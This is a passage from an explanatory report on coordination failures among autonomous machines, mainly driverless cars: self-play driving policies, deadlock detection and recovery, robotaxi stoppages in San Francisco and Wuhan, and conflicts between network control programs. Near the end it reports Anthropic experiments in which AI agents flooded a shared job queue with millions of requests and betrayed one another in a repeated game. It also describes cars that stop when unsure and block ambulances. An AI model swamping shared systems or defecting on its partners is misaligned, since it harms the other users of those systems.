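Beating programs designed for each test is impressive, but some tests were more familiar than others, since Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers devised one. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of them.

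The tests included traffic that Gigaflow had never trained with. However, the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax used a simple formula to set their speed from the gap ahead, and CARLA's cars also followed fixed rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no tests against another company's driving software or on a real road. A third of the policy's recorded faults in CARLA were gridlocks, which the researchers blame on CARLA's own cars and treat as a limitation of the test. CARLA's cars may well have been at fault, but the gridlocks still occurred between separately built programs.

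The policy drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For this test, the researchers filled the roads with copies of the policy, set every copy to drive cautiously, and reduced the random disturbances. The figure is therefore a self-play score, like the 23.97 that the basic Hanabi agents earned with their own partners.

### Attempts to repeat and improve on it

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce the approach of Apple's Gigaflow on a detailed map of their own city, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA's three groups of routes, well below Gigaflow's 92 to 99. Much of the gap has little to do with other cars. Many of the red-light faults, for example, arose because CARLA counts violations differently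 from the Tartu simulator. The better policy collided with other vehicles at a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

Self-play, however, can hide some of these failures. The Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met another coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved. The policy had learned to rely on other cars to help resolve such situations, but CARLA's cars did not help.

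Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters between two copies of their policy at junctions and roundabouts. One car was on the main road, and the other had to give way at a line on a side road. The copies never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases. The copies had evidently learned another way of settling which car goes first that worked for both. A car that follows the traffic code could end up waiting for a Tartu car that is waiting for it, or have one pull out in front of it.

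In the training records, nearly half of the collisions involved at least one car with an unusually low penalty for colliding, although only about a fifth of random pairs would include one. The other driver's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver, however careful, can do only so much to prevent a crash.

Apple's policy might have done better in these encounters, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of its size and had between 57 and 630 years of simulated practice, compared with its 9,500. But greater scale alone would not create an incentive to follow the traffic code if copies of the policy could already drive together without it.

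Other groups now counter this by training partly on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on Gigaflow. Their method rewards a car for reaching its goal safely and for staying close to human driving, and needs only 30 minutes of human examples. The resulting policies coordinate well with unseen recordings of human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving for the same purpose.

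Several other projects make the simulated world more varied or realistic. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and road users that all moved in much the same way. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different goals and ways of moving, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy on images instead of exact positions.

Self-play may also matter less than Gigaflow's scores suggest. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training just one car in the same simulator. The self-play versions did about as well across six tests, with no consistent advantage, even though they trained for twice as many updates.

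### Can variety stand in for tomorrow's partners?

One objection to this view is that nobody can train a car alongside software that doesn't exist yet. A rival may release a new model next year or update an existing one overnight, and either may behave unlike anything in the training traffic.

Supporters reply that the training traffic doesn't have to include the exact newcomer. If it covers a wide enough range of behaviour, the newcomer will resemble something the car has already dealt with. The evidence partly supports this. Zhang and colleagues' agent worked well with people after training only with other programs, and Gigaflow drove well among rule-based cars it had not trained with.

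But the range has to include the differences that matter, and a single team may vary the wrong things. As *SHRED* points out, Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from changing the settings of one shared network. This produces timid and reckless drivers, but they all learned together what the others usually do. A careful stranger with a different rule about who goes first could surprise them more than a reckless copy would. The Tartu copies also had varied temperaments in training, yet they developed their own way of deciding who goes first.

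Human driving data could help here by giving separately built cars a shared set of conventions. Two makers that never communicate could both train their cars to behave like local drivers, which would make the cars more likely to understand each other too. This wouldn't help much where local drivers use a wave or a glance to decide who goes first, since the cars could copy the pause but might not recognise the signal to go.

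## Do cautious vehicles keep traffic moving?

A car that copies a local driver's pause at a junction but doesn't recognise the wave that follows will stay where it is. It does well in any count of collisions because it hits nobody, but such counts don't measure whether traffic would keep moving on a street full of these cars.

### Avoiding collisions and making progress

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement. A *safety* requirement is that something bad never happens, such as two cars touching. A *liveness* requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting through the junction. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in the 1970s for programs that run side by side and share data.

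A car that never leaves its parking space meets the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement. The same can happen under any rule that always lets a car stop. RSS, for example, never requires a car to speed up, so two cars that meet at a narrow gap can both wait there indefinitely without breaking its rules. Adding a duty to keep moving would not be a simple fix, because a car might then have to choose between clearing the junction and keeping a safe distance.

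Liveness is also harder to test. A recording can show a collision, but it can't prove that two stationary cars would never have moved, since one might have set off a second after the recording ended. Testers therefore set a deadline, such as two minutes for every car to get through, and count anything slower as a failure. The right deadline depends on the situation, since two minutes is tolerable on a quiet street but far too long when the cars are blocking an ambulance.

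Caution can also slow traffic without stopping it. At 72 km/h, a lane of 5 m cars that keep the 40.4 m gap from the earlier RSS example carries about 1,590 cars an hour. A busy motorway lane of human drivers carries roughly 2,000. At the same speed of 72 km/h, a gap of 12.8 m would allow about 4,040.

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo says that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that road rules can conflict. In his example, a delivery truck has stopped in the lane, and a driver shouldn't cross the double yellow line to get around it but shouldn't obstruct traffic by waiting behind it either.

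### Recognising a deadlock

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for deadlocks among simulated driverless cars. The program uses a *wait-for graph*, a diagram with a dot for each car and an arrow from one car to another if the first is waiting for the second to move. The arrows form a closed loop in a deadlock, whereas in a queue at a red light they all point forward and the queue clears when the light changes.

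The difficulty is to draw the arrows, because a driving program that has learned from experience usually can't report what it is waiting for. Cheng and colleagues infer this from the cars' movements. They draw an arrow from car A to car B if two conditions hold:

- A has stayed below 0.01 m/s for long enough to count as stationary, which they set at five seconds.
- The path that A seemed about to take before it stopped overlaps with B's predicted path, in both place and time.

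The program then looks for scenarios that produce a circle. It runs a scenario and scores it by how many of the cars' paths cross and how close together in time the cars reach a crossing point. It keeps the more promising scenarios and changes their routes or start times. For example, if one car reaches the crossing point after 14 seconds and another after 10, the program starts the first two seconds earlier and the second two seconds later, so that both should arrive after 12.

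The researchers tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Roach learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA consists of separate programmed modules and lets cars communicate and cooperate. The tests took place at a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, with at most about six driverless cars, all running the same system. For comparison, they also used purely random scenarios and DoppelTest, an existing tool that looks for safety violations among several driverless cars. Each run of a search lasted two hours, and the figures below are averages over five runs.

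| System | Search method | Deadlocks flagged by the program | Deadlocks confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlocks across the two systems combined, compared with 58.8 for DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives. People who watched the recordings confirmed only about half of STCLocker's cases (94.6), but that was still nearly three times the 34.2 they confirmed for DoppelTest.

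Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, because STCLocker flagged about half as many deadlocks for it. They suggest that OpenCDA's cooperation rules depend too much on the order in which cars decide. But the totals that people confirmed are almost equal, at 46.4 and 48.2, so most of that difference comes from false alarms. The random scenarios better support their conclusion, since people confirmed four times as many deadlocks there for OpenCDA as for Roach.

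Communication did not prevent deadlocks in either case. In one OpenCDA example, a car slowed down to join a convoy behind another car. The lead car slowed down to keep clear of it, and both stopped.

A program designed to find failures can't measure how often they occur on roads. The random scenarios give a slightly better indication. Each took about 57 seconds to process, so a two-hour run could cover roughly 127, or about 500 across the four locations if each run covered one location. By that estimate, people confirmed a deadlock in about 1% of random scenarios for Roach and 4% for OpenCDA. Even these figures are for several cars sent on arbitrary routes through one small area, with perfect information about their surroundings and no remote staff to help.

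### Getting out of a deadlock

Since testing is unlikely to remove every deadlock, cars also need a way to recover from one. In *A-DRIVE*, Aoki and Rajkumar (2022) designed a recovery procedure that allows for errors in a car's clock and position estimate. Because of such errors, two cars that arrive at almost the same time may each calculate that the other came first. A car that has unknowingly rolled past its stop line can block the oncoming traffic it is waiting for. On a long single-track road, two cars may not detect each other until both are well inside.

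A car using A-DRIVE detects a deadlock from its map, its sensors, any radio messages and the time it has been waiting. Three rules then determine who goes first:

1. A car inside the shared stretch of road goes before a car outside it, because somebody has to leave before anyone else can enter.
2. If both cars are inside, the one that would find it harder to back up goes first.
3. If both are outside, random numbers decide.

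The second rule needs a measure of how hard it is to back up. Aoki and Rajkumar use

*cost* = *s* × *D* + *t* × *N*,

where *D* is the distance back to a passing place, *N* is the number of cars behind, and *s* and *t* are weights. Cars with radios can compare their costs directly. A car without one can usually see only whether there is a car behind it, so it sets *N* to 0 or 1. It then waits for a time proportional to its cost, plus a small random amount, before it backs up.

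Suppose car A is 60 m past the last passing place and has a car behind it, while car B is 20 m past one and has nobody behind. If each metre counts as 1 point and a following car as 20, the difficulty of backing up is 80 for A and 20 for B. If each car waits a tenth of a second per point before backing up, A will wait about 8 seconds and B about 2. B therefore backs up first and A can then drive forward, without either car sending a message.

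A random wait matters when delay would be equally bad for both cars. Suppose two cars at a junction each wait a random whole number of seconds, from one to five, before setting off, with each number equally likely. The chance that both draw the same wait is one in five. If the waits differ, one car sets off first, and the other sees it move and stays put. If they tie, both stop and draw again. The chance of three ties in a row is one in 125.

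Four cars at a crossroads need more rounds because exactly one must draw the shortest wait, which happens in 64% of rounds. The chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is about 0.6%.

Random choice barely helped the two cars in the earlier narrow-gap example, because they had to decide once, at the same moment. Here the cars can watch each other and try again. The possible waiting times must differ enough for one car to notice that the other has moved, or both will set off and then brake.

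Random waits don't require rival makers to agree on a protocol. A car that always waits three seconds will tie only one time in five with a car that draws its wait at random. A maker could, however, choose waits that let its cars usually go first.

When two computers sharing an Ethernet cable transmit at once, each waits a random time before trying again. Aoki and Rajkumar don't rely on random waits alone, because a computer can resend a message almost instantly, but reversing a car takes time and reversing a whole queue takes much longer.

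A-DRIVE was tested in simulations of a road with one lane closed and between 200 and 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. It was compared with a fixed rule under which cars in the lower-priority lane always had to back up. The two performed about equally well in light traffic, but A-DRIVE caused shorter delays in heavy traffic, particularly for the worst-affected cars. The fixed rule is a weak baseline, since it can make the same cars reverse repeatedly, whereas real roadworks often have temporary lights that let each side through in turn. The results also come from simulated connected cars, so they don't show how a human driver would react to a self-driving car that suddenly reversed.

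### When braking grows along a line of cars

Traffic can also stop because of *string instability*, even when vehicles aren't waiting for each other in a circle. Each car in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead, so a small disturbance at the front becomes a large one further back.

Suppose each car slows by 1.15 times as much as the car in front. If the first car slows by 5 km/h, the tenth car behind it slows by about 20 km/h (5 × 1.15¹⁰). The twentieth would have to slow by about 82 km/h, so if everyone had been driving at 80 km/h, it would stop completely. Drivers at the back will find no crash or obstacle when they reach the place where the jam began.

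Researchers at General Motors worked out in the 1950s when this happens in a simple model. Each car brakes or accelerates in proportion to the difference between its speed and that of the car ahead, after a delay of *τ* seconds. Let *λ* be the strength of the response. If the leader's speed rises and falls at angular frequency *ω* (2π divided by the time for one full cycle), the follower's swings are larger or smaller by a factor *G*, where

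*G*² = *λ*² / (*λ*² + *ω*² − 2*λω* sin *ωτ*).

*G* is greater than 1 if 2*λ* sin *ωτ* is greater than *ω*. For slow swings, sin *ωτ* is almost equal to *ωτ*, so the line amplifies them whenever *λτ* is above 0.5. But a single follower still settles behind its leader as long as *λτ* is below about 1.57. When *λτ* is between these two values, a car can pass a test with one other car and still cause a jam in a long line.

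Ordinary driving can produce a gain of 1.15. In this model, it occurs if each car reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.43 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed difference, while the leader's speed rises and falls about every 11 seconds.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, has let researchers test this on real roads. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, George Gunter and colleagues studied seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and found that all seven were string unstable, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass back through a line of such cars. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested lines of cars from several makers and found that these systems, too, generally amplified disturbances.

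Automation can also smooth traffic. In an experiment that Raphael Stern and colleagues published in 2018, more than 20 cars drove around a circular track, and the human drivers soon produced stop-and-go waves. One automated car programmed to smooth the flow was enough to dampen the waves. These studies covered driver-assistance systems and an experimental controller, so they don't establish how a line of robotaxis would behave. But they show that keeping a safe distance from the car ahead isn't enough for smooth traffic, so engineers have to design for smooth flow as well.

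### What has happened on the street

News reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many driverless cars that stopped where they shouldn't have. Only some of these cars were blocking one another, and many would have stopped even with no other driverless car nearby.

The Miami Beach standoff looks like a case of mutual waiting. In the San Francisco dead-end incident of December 2025, the cars got in each other's way but may not have been in a true deadlock. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), the third car appeared to stop when it sensed the two that had touched. If those two had stopped because of the contact, they were not waiting for the third car, so the waiting was not mutual.

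Some reports don't give enough information to tell why the vehicles stopped. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a driver describes being stuck behind two Waymo cars at a junction for 50 minutes before she called the police. Each car may have been waiting for the other, or one may have broken down in front of the other.

In spring 2026, empty Waymo cars repeatedly drove into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turned around and drove out. A resident quoted in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) put the number at 50 between 6 and 7 one morning. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars gather in certain busy areas so that they can respond quickly to demand (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). It later announced that it had fixed the routing problem but, according to Carscoops,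 did not explain what had gone wrong.

Waymo robotaxis got stuck in an Atlanta neighborhood after residents put up a children's traffic sign to keep them out. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports a dozen or more stuck cars, while Gadget Review's *Empty Waymo Robotaxis Swarm Atlanta Neighborhood, Circle Cul-De-Sac For Hours* reports eight and says they couldn't find a way to turn around.

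Waymo's routing probably caused the crowding, because dozens of independently routed cars would be unlikely to end up in the same dead end. Each car then had reason to stop at the sign, whatever the others did. Once several had stopped in a small space, they probably also blocked one another, but the reports don't establish this. The incident is better evidence that one company can send too many cars to the same place than that its cars can't negotiate.

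BGR also describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin. The car stood across the road, crept forward and stopped again before turning into a parking garage. BGR's account involves no other driverless car, so this was one car's failure to deal with people.

In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety agency, complained of a pattern of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. The extract in Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* mentions cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or did not respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency planned to meet developers by the end of the year and warned that it could use its enforcement powers.

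These cases show that stopping isn't always the safe choice, because a stopped car may keep an ambulance from reaching a dying person. A count of collisions would leave out that harm, since the car hit nothing. The cases don't show that driverless cars deadlock with one another.

Small reported that Waymo cars blocked intersections after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at around a dozen and attributes the problem to heavy traffic, large crowds and unexpected road closures. Some of the cars ran out of battery, and Waymo needed its roadside crew and tow trucks to clear them. The original causes lay outside the fleet, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, but the stranded cars then blocked the traffic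 behind them.

The street reports are therefore only weak evidence that cautious cars often deadlock with one another. They are much better evidence that a car that stops when unsure can cause serious trouble, especially when many cars are unsure at once. Both problems count against the idea that a vehicle is safe as long as it doesn't cause a crash.

### Records that would settle the question

Online videos are a poor guide to how often robotaxis block traffic, because people film long or strange stoppages and rarely post two robotaxis settling who goes first at a junction in three seconds. Crash reports don't show how common stoppages are either, because a car can block a road for an hour without hitting anything.

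A useful record would include every unplanned stop longer than, say, 30 seconds. For each stop, the company would log what the car was waiting for, whether that was another driverless car, how the stop ended and whether remote staff had to help. It would also need to estimate the delay to other people, since a delay to an empty taxi matters little in itself. Human drivers also double-park, stall and block junctions, so researchers would need the same figures for them on the same streets.

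The number of stops means little without knowing how many meetings between driverless cars went smoothly. Ten deadlocks would be alarming in a thousand meetings but would hardly matter in ten million. Companies could count these meetings from the positions their cars already record, though they would have to share data to count meetings between rival fleets.

Fleet growth provides another test. If a city's fleet doubles on the same streets and each car stops for reasons of its own, total stops should also roughly double. Meetings between driverless cars should increase about fourfold, because there are twice as many cars and each meets twice as many others. If mutual deadlocks are a serious problem, stops per car should therefore rise as the fleet grows, unless the software improves. Researchers could separate the effect of more frequent meetings from that of better software by comparing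 busy and quiet districts that use the same software version.

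## Is a fleet safer with the same software or with different software?

Cars that run the same software follow the same conventions, which helps when two of them have to coordinate, for example on which side to pass. They also share the same flaws, so when one car mishandles a situation, every other car nearby will mishandle it at the same moment. A city with several makers' cars is less exposed to any one flaw, but cars with different conventions will then have to coordinate with each other.

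### Different software and clashing rules

The most direct comparison is the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues. Two language models, one trained on an American rule for emergency vehicles and the other on an opposite Indian rule, blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the extra training itself or from the opposite rules the models learned. Testing two models that had both learned the American rule would separate these effects, but Hammond and colleagues do not report that test. Those models would presumably have both pulled right and let the ambulance through.

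They acknowledge that the experiment may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously, whereas the models only chose simple actions such as "move to right lane". Cars in one country would normally follow the same law on ambulances, so real clashes are more likely over matters the law leaves open, such as who backs up on a narrow street. Like the low cross-play scores in Hanabi, the result shows only that separately trained machines can clash badly.

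Hammond and colleagues also suggest that two systems derived from the same underlying model may predict each other more easily, which is an advantage beyond having the same rules.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance staff before it goes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff send the car advice rather than steer it, and the car then usually proceeds. So many cars requested confirmation during the outage that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

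Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so the total doesn't show how many stops the blackout added.

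*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the outage, against six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless vehicle. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency warns that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the outage's, and that busy staff did not record everything.

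The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline existed partly to get stuck cars moved, but it also relied on people, and the same event overloaded it. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had also caused the slow answers on the hotline.

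Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, which fits Waymo's explanation of a backlog better than a lost mobile connection, which some experts initially suspected. Patchy reception may still have contributed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had designed each car to ask staff for help and wait when it was unsure, and this caused trouble when hundreds of cars needed the same staff.

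Some of the cars also blocked others, as Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Mission Local (2025) described groups of two, three and as many as five Waymo cars stalled together. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the last car's request frees none of them, so staff need to help the front car first. Smith argues that this may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

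### How a queue of questions builds up

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every two hours. That makes about 8 requests a minute across the fleet, which keeps the staff busy only about a fifth of the time.

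Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If answers still came immediately, the fleet would send about 95 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. So the queue grows until enough cars are stopped that the rest send only 40 requests a minute.

At that point, the 1,000 cars share 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 25 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving and half a minute receiving help. The other 14.5 minutes are waiting time. The same calculation gives the results for other rates of asking, ignoring random variation:

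| Driving time between requests | Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 33 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20 minutes | 49 | 4.5 minutes | 180 |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 14.5 minutes | 580 |
| 5 minutes | 182 | 19.5 minutes | 780 |

Demand can quadruple from its normal level with hardly any effect on the wait, so the wait gives little warning of trouble, but a further increase of about 50% leaves 180 cars stopped in the road. Waymo's cars also coped for several hours before the backlog formed. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of staff on duty, so nobody outside the company can check whether it crossed a similar threshold.

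If two companies split the fleet, each would have 500 cars and 10 staff, and the average wait would still be 14.5 minutes. If one company's cars could pass dark traffic lights without asking staff, half the fleet would keep moving. If the two companies also pooled their staff, the average wait would fall to about 3.4 minutes, because staff who would otherwise be idle could help the stranded cars. Different software therefore helps in a blackout only if it responds differently to dark traffic lights.

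The company could also hire about 50 staff instead of 20, or make its cars send fewer requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which makes its cars more likely to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it gets an alert when requests suddenly rise. An advantage of a uniform fleet is that one update can reach every car.

### Wuhan and other fleet-wide failures

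Apollo Go had a somewhat similar stoppage in Wuhan three months later. At least 100 of the company's more than 1,000 cars in the city stopped, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If most of the others were on the road and ran the same software, that software can't be the whole explanation, and something else that the stopped cars shared must have failed too.

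Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. The doors could open, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic. TechNode (2026) reports that the cars' emergency buttons failed, the customer service lines were busy, and the stationary cars led to several rear-end collisions. As in San Francisco, people could not reach the company when many of its cars failed at once.

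By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. If this unconfirmed explanation is correct, a rival's cars could have kept going only if they did not depend on the same connection or could drive safely without one. According to the commentary, a draft national standard would require cars to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

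Rival companies were affected too, because Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and did not resume until they had reviewed the whole industry.

Weaknesses shared by Waymo's cars caused more trouble in 2026. In May, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area after heavy rain left its cars blocking flooded streets in San Francisco, CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports.

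Earlier that month, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on a California freeway. The state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incidents of this kind. Kelety reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix and Miami. These cases show that a weakness in shared software can remove a service from several cities at once, which will matter more as people come to rely on it. Little in these cases suggests that one car's behaviour misled another.

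Different software would not protect a fleet from every shared problem. In the San Francisco gridlock of 4 July 2026, for example, another company's electric cars might have run out of charge just as some of Waymo's did.

### When identical machines make the same choice

Making the same choice helps when two cars must keep to the same side of the road, but not when only one can go first, as at the narrow gap. Identical cars can also trigger reactions in each other. In late July 2024, Waymo cars began honking at one another in a San Francisco car park, often in the middle of the night. A car honked when another reversed towards it, and this caused chain reactions, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. Waymo explained that the software was meant to prevent slow-speed crashes, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024).

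A horn can warn a human driver who is backing up without looking, but it did not stop the other Waymo cars from manoeuvring and honking. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the noise continued after at least two software updates. The harm was mostly lost sleep, but one company had built all the cars, so vehicles in a uniform fleet can still conflict with one another.

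Software agents built from one model can be even more alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents built a computer game together. Each agent could create a *branch*, a separate line of work within the shared code. All 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The name was sensible, but each branch in a shared store of code needs a different name.

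When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another. In a repeated game where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

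Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. As with the remote staff in a blackout, more frequent requests did not increase how many the system could handle.

Similarity may not be the main cause of that flood. An agent that asks constantly can get in ahead of one that asks once a minute, so agents from different companies might also end up asking constantly. Testing several companies' models together would show how much similarity matters. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds and not all use its models. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says this may not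 work with every model or set of instructions.

Using several suppliers may also provide less variety than it appears to. Hammond and colleagues note that companies train their models on overlapping data, and sometimes on text that other models produced, so models from different suppliers could make the same mistake. Identical software does not prevent conflict either if the agents' users want different things. In another Anthropic experiment, copies of one model came into conflict when they received contradictory instructions.

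### Which danger is larger

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose *k* makers each run an equal share of a large fleet, and their software has serious faults equally often but at different times. Let *A* be the average harm from mass failures if one maker ran every car, and *B* the average harm from clashes if cars only ever met cars from other makers.

With *k* makers, faults happen *k* times as often, but each one stops only 1/*k* of the cars. If harm were proportional to the number of stopped cars, the total would stay the same. But many cars stopped together do disproportionate harm, so suppose that harm grows with the square of the number. Each fault then does 1/*k*² as much harm, and the total from mass failures falls to *A*/*k*. Meanwhile, if cars meet at random, a share 1 − 1/*k* of all meetings is between different makers. The total harm is

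*A*/*k* + *B*(1 − 1/*k*) = *B* + (*A* − *B*)/*k*.

Adding makers therefore reduces the harm if *A* is larger than *B*, and increases it if *B* is larger. Common traffic conventions would reduce *B* without making the cars' faults more alike, which strengthens the case for several makers.

On present evidence, *A* looks larger. At least 100 cars stopped together in Wuhan, and in San Francisco hundreds of cars needed help from the same staff at once, which contributed to serious delays. The evidence for clashes between different makers' machines comes mainly from simulations, card games and a 2007 race between prototypes. No street report from 2025 or 2026 describes anywhere near a hundred cars stranded because two companies followed different rules.

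That comparison is not entirely fair. Most driverless cars that have met on the street so far probably belonged to the same company, so cars from different makers have had few chances to clash. San Francisco expects several more companies to operate driverless vehicles there, which may provide better evidence.

Another assumption in the model is that different makers' faults are independent. But a blackout affects every maker's cars at once, and if they all stop to ask for help, it makes little difference who wrote their software. A city would gain more from having several makers if their cars followed the same rules of the road but did not all rely on the same mobile network or the same staff.

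A company that runs a fleet alone can still limit the damage from a shared mistake. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. If a new version goes to a tenth of the cars first, a fault in it can strand only those cars. But a gradual release probably wouldn't have exposed the problem with Waymo's confirmation requests, since the company says they had worked well in smaller outages. A mock disaster drill, which Koopman recommended after the blackout, would have been more likely to expose it if the drill had sent staff as many requests as a full fleet would.

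## Can a trade-off between machines be settled in the moment?

Machines can also conflict because people have given them different jobs. A company may buy one program to save energy and another to handle data faster, and both may work by changing the same setting. Neither program is faulty, and a shared convention wouldn't reconcile them, because advancing one aim sets back the other. Either the machines find a compromise when the conflict arises, or people decide beforehand which aim takes priority.

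### Two programs and one base station

Mobile phone networks are the best-studied case. Under an approach called *Open RAN* (RAN stands for radio access network, the part that connects phones by radio), an operator can buy control programs from rival suppliers and run them side by side. The programs adjust the settings of base stations, some of them at intervals of well under a second. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict, as Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues explain in *PACIFISTA* (2024):

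- In a **direct** conflict, two programs control the same setting. For example, an energy-saving program lowers a base station's transmit power while a coverage program raises it.
- In an **indirect** conflict, they control different settings, but engineers can observe that one affects the other or that both affect the same result. One program may tilt an antenna while another adjusts when phones switch to a neighbouring base station, and both changes move the boundary between the two stations.
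- In an **implicit** conflict, the settings also affect each other's results, but engineers can't observe the connection beforehand. A program that protects certain users' service may interfere in this way with one that tries to reduce switching between stations.

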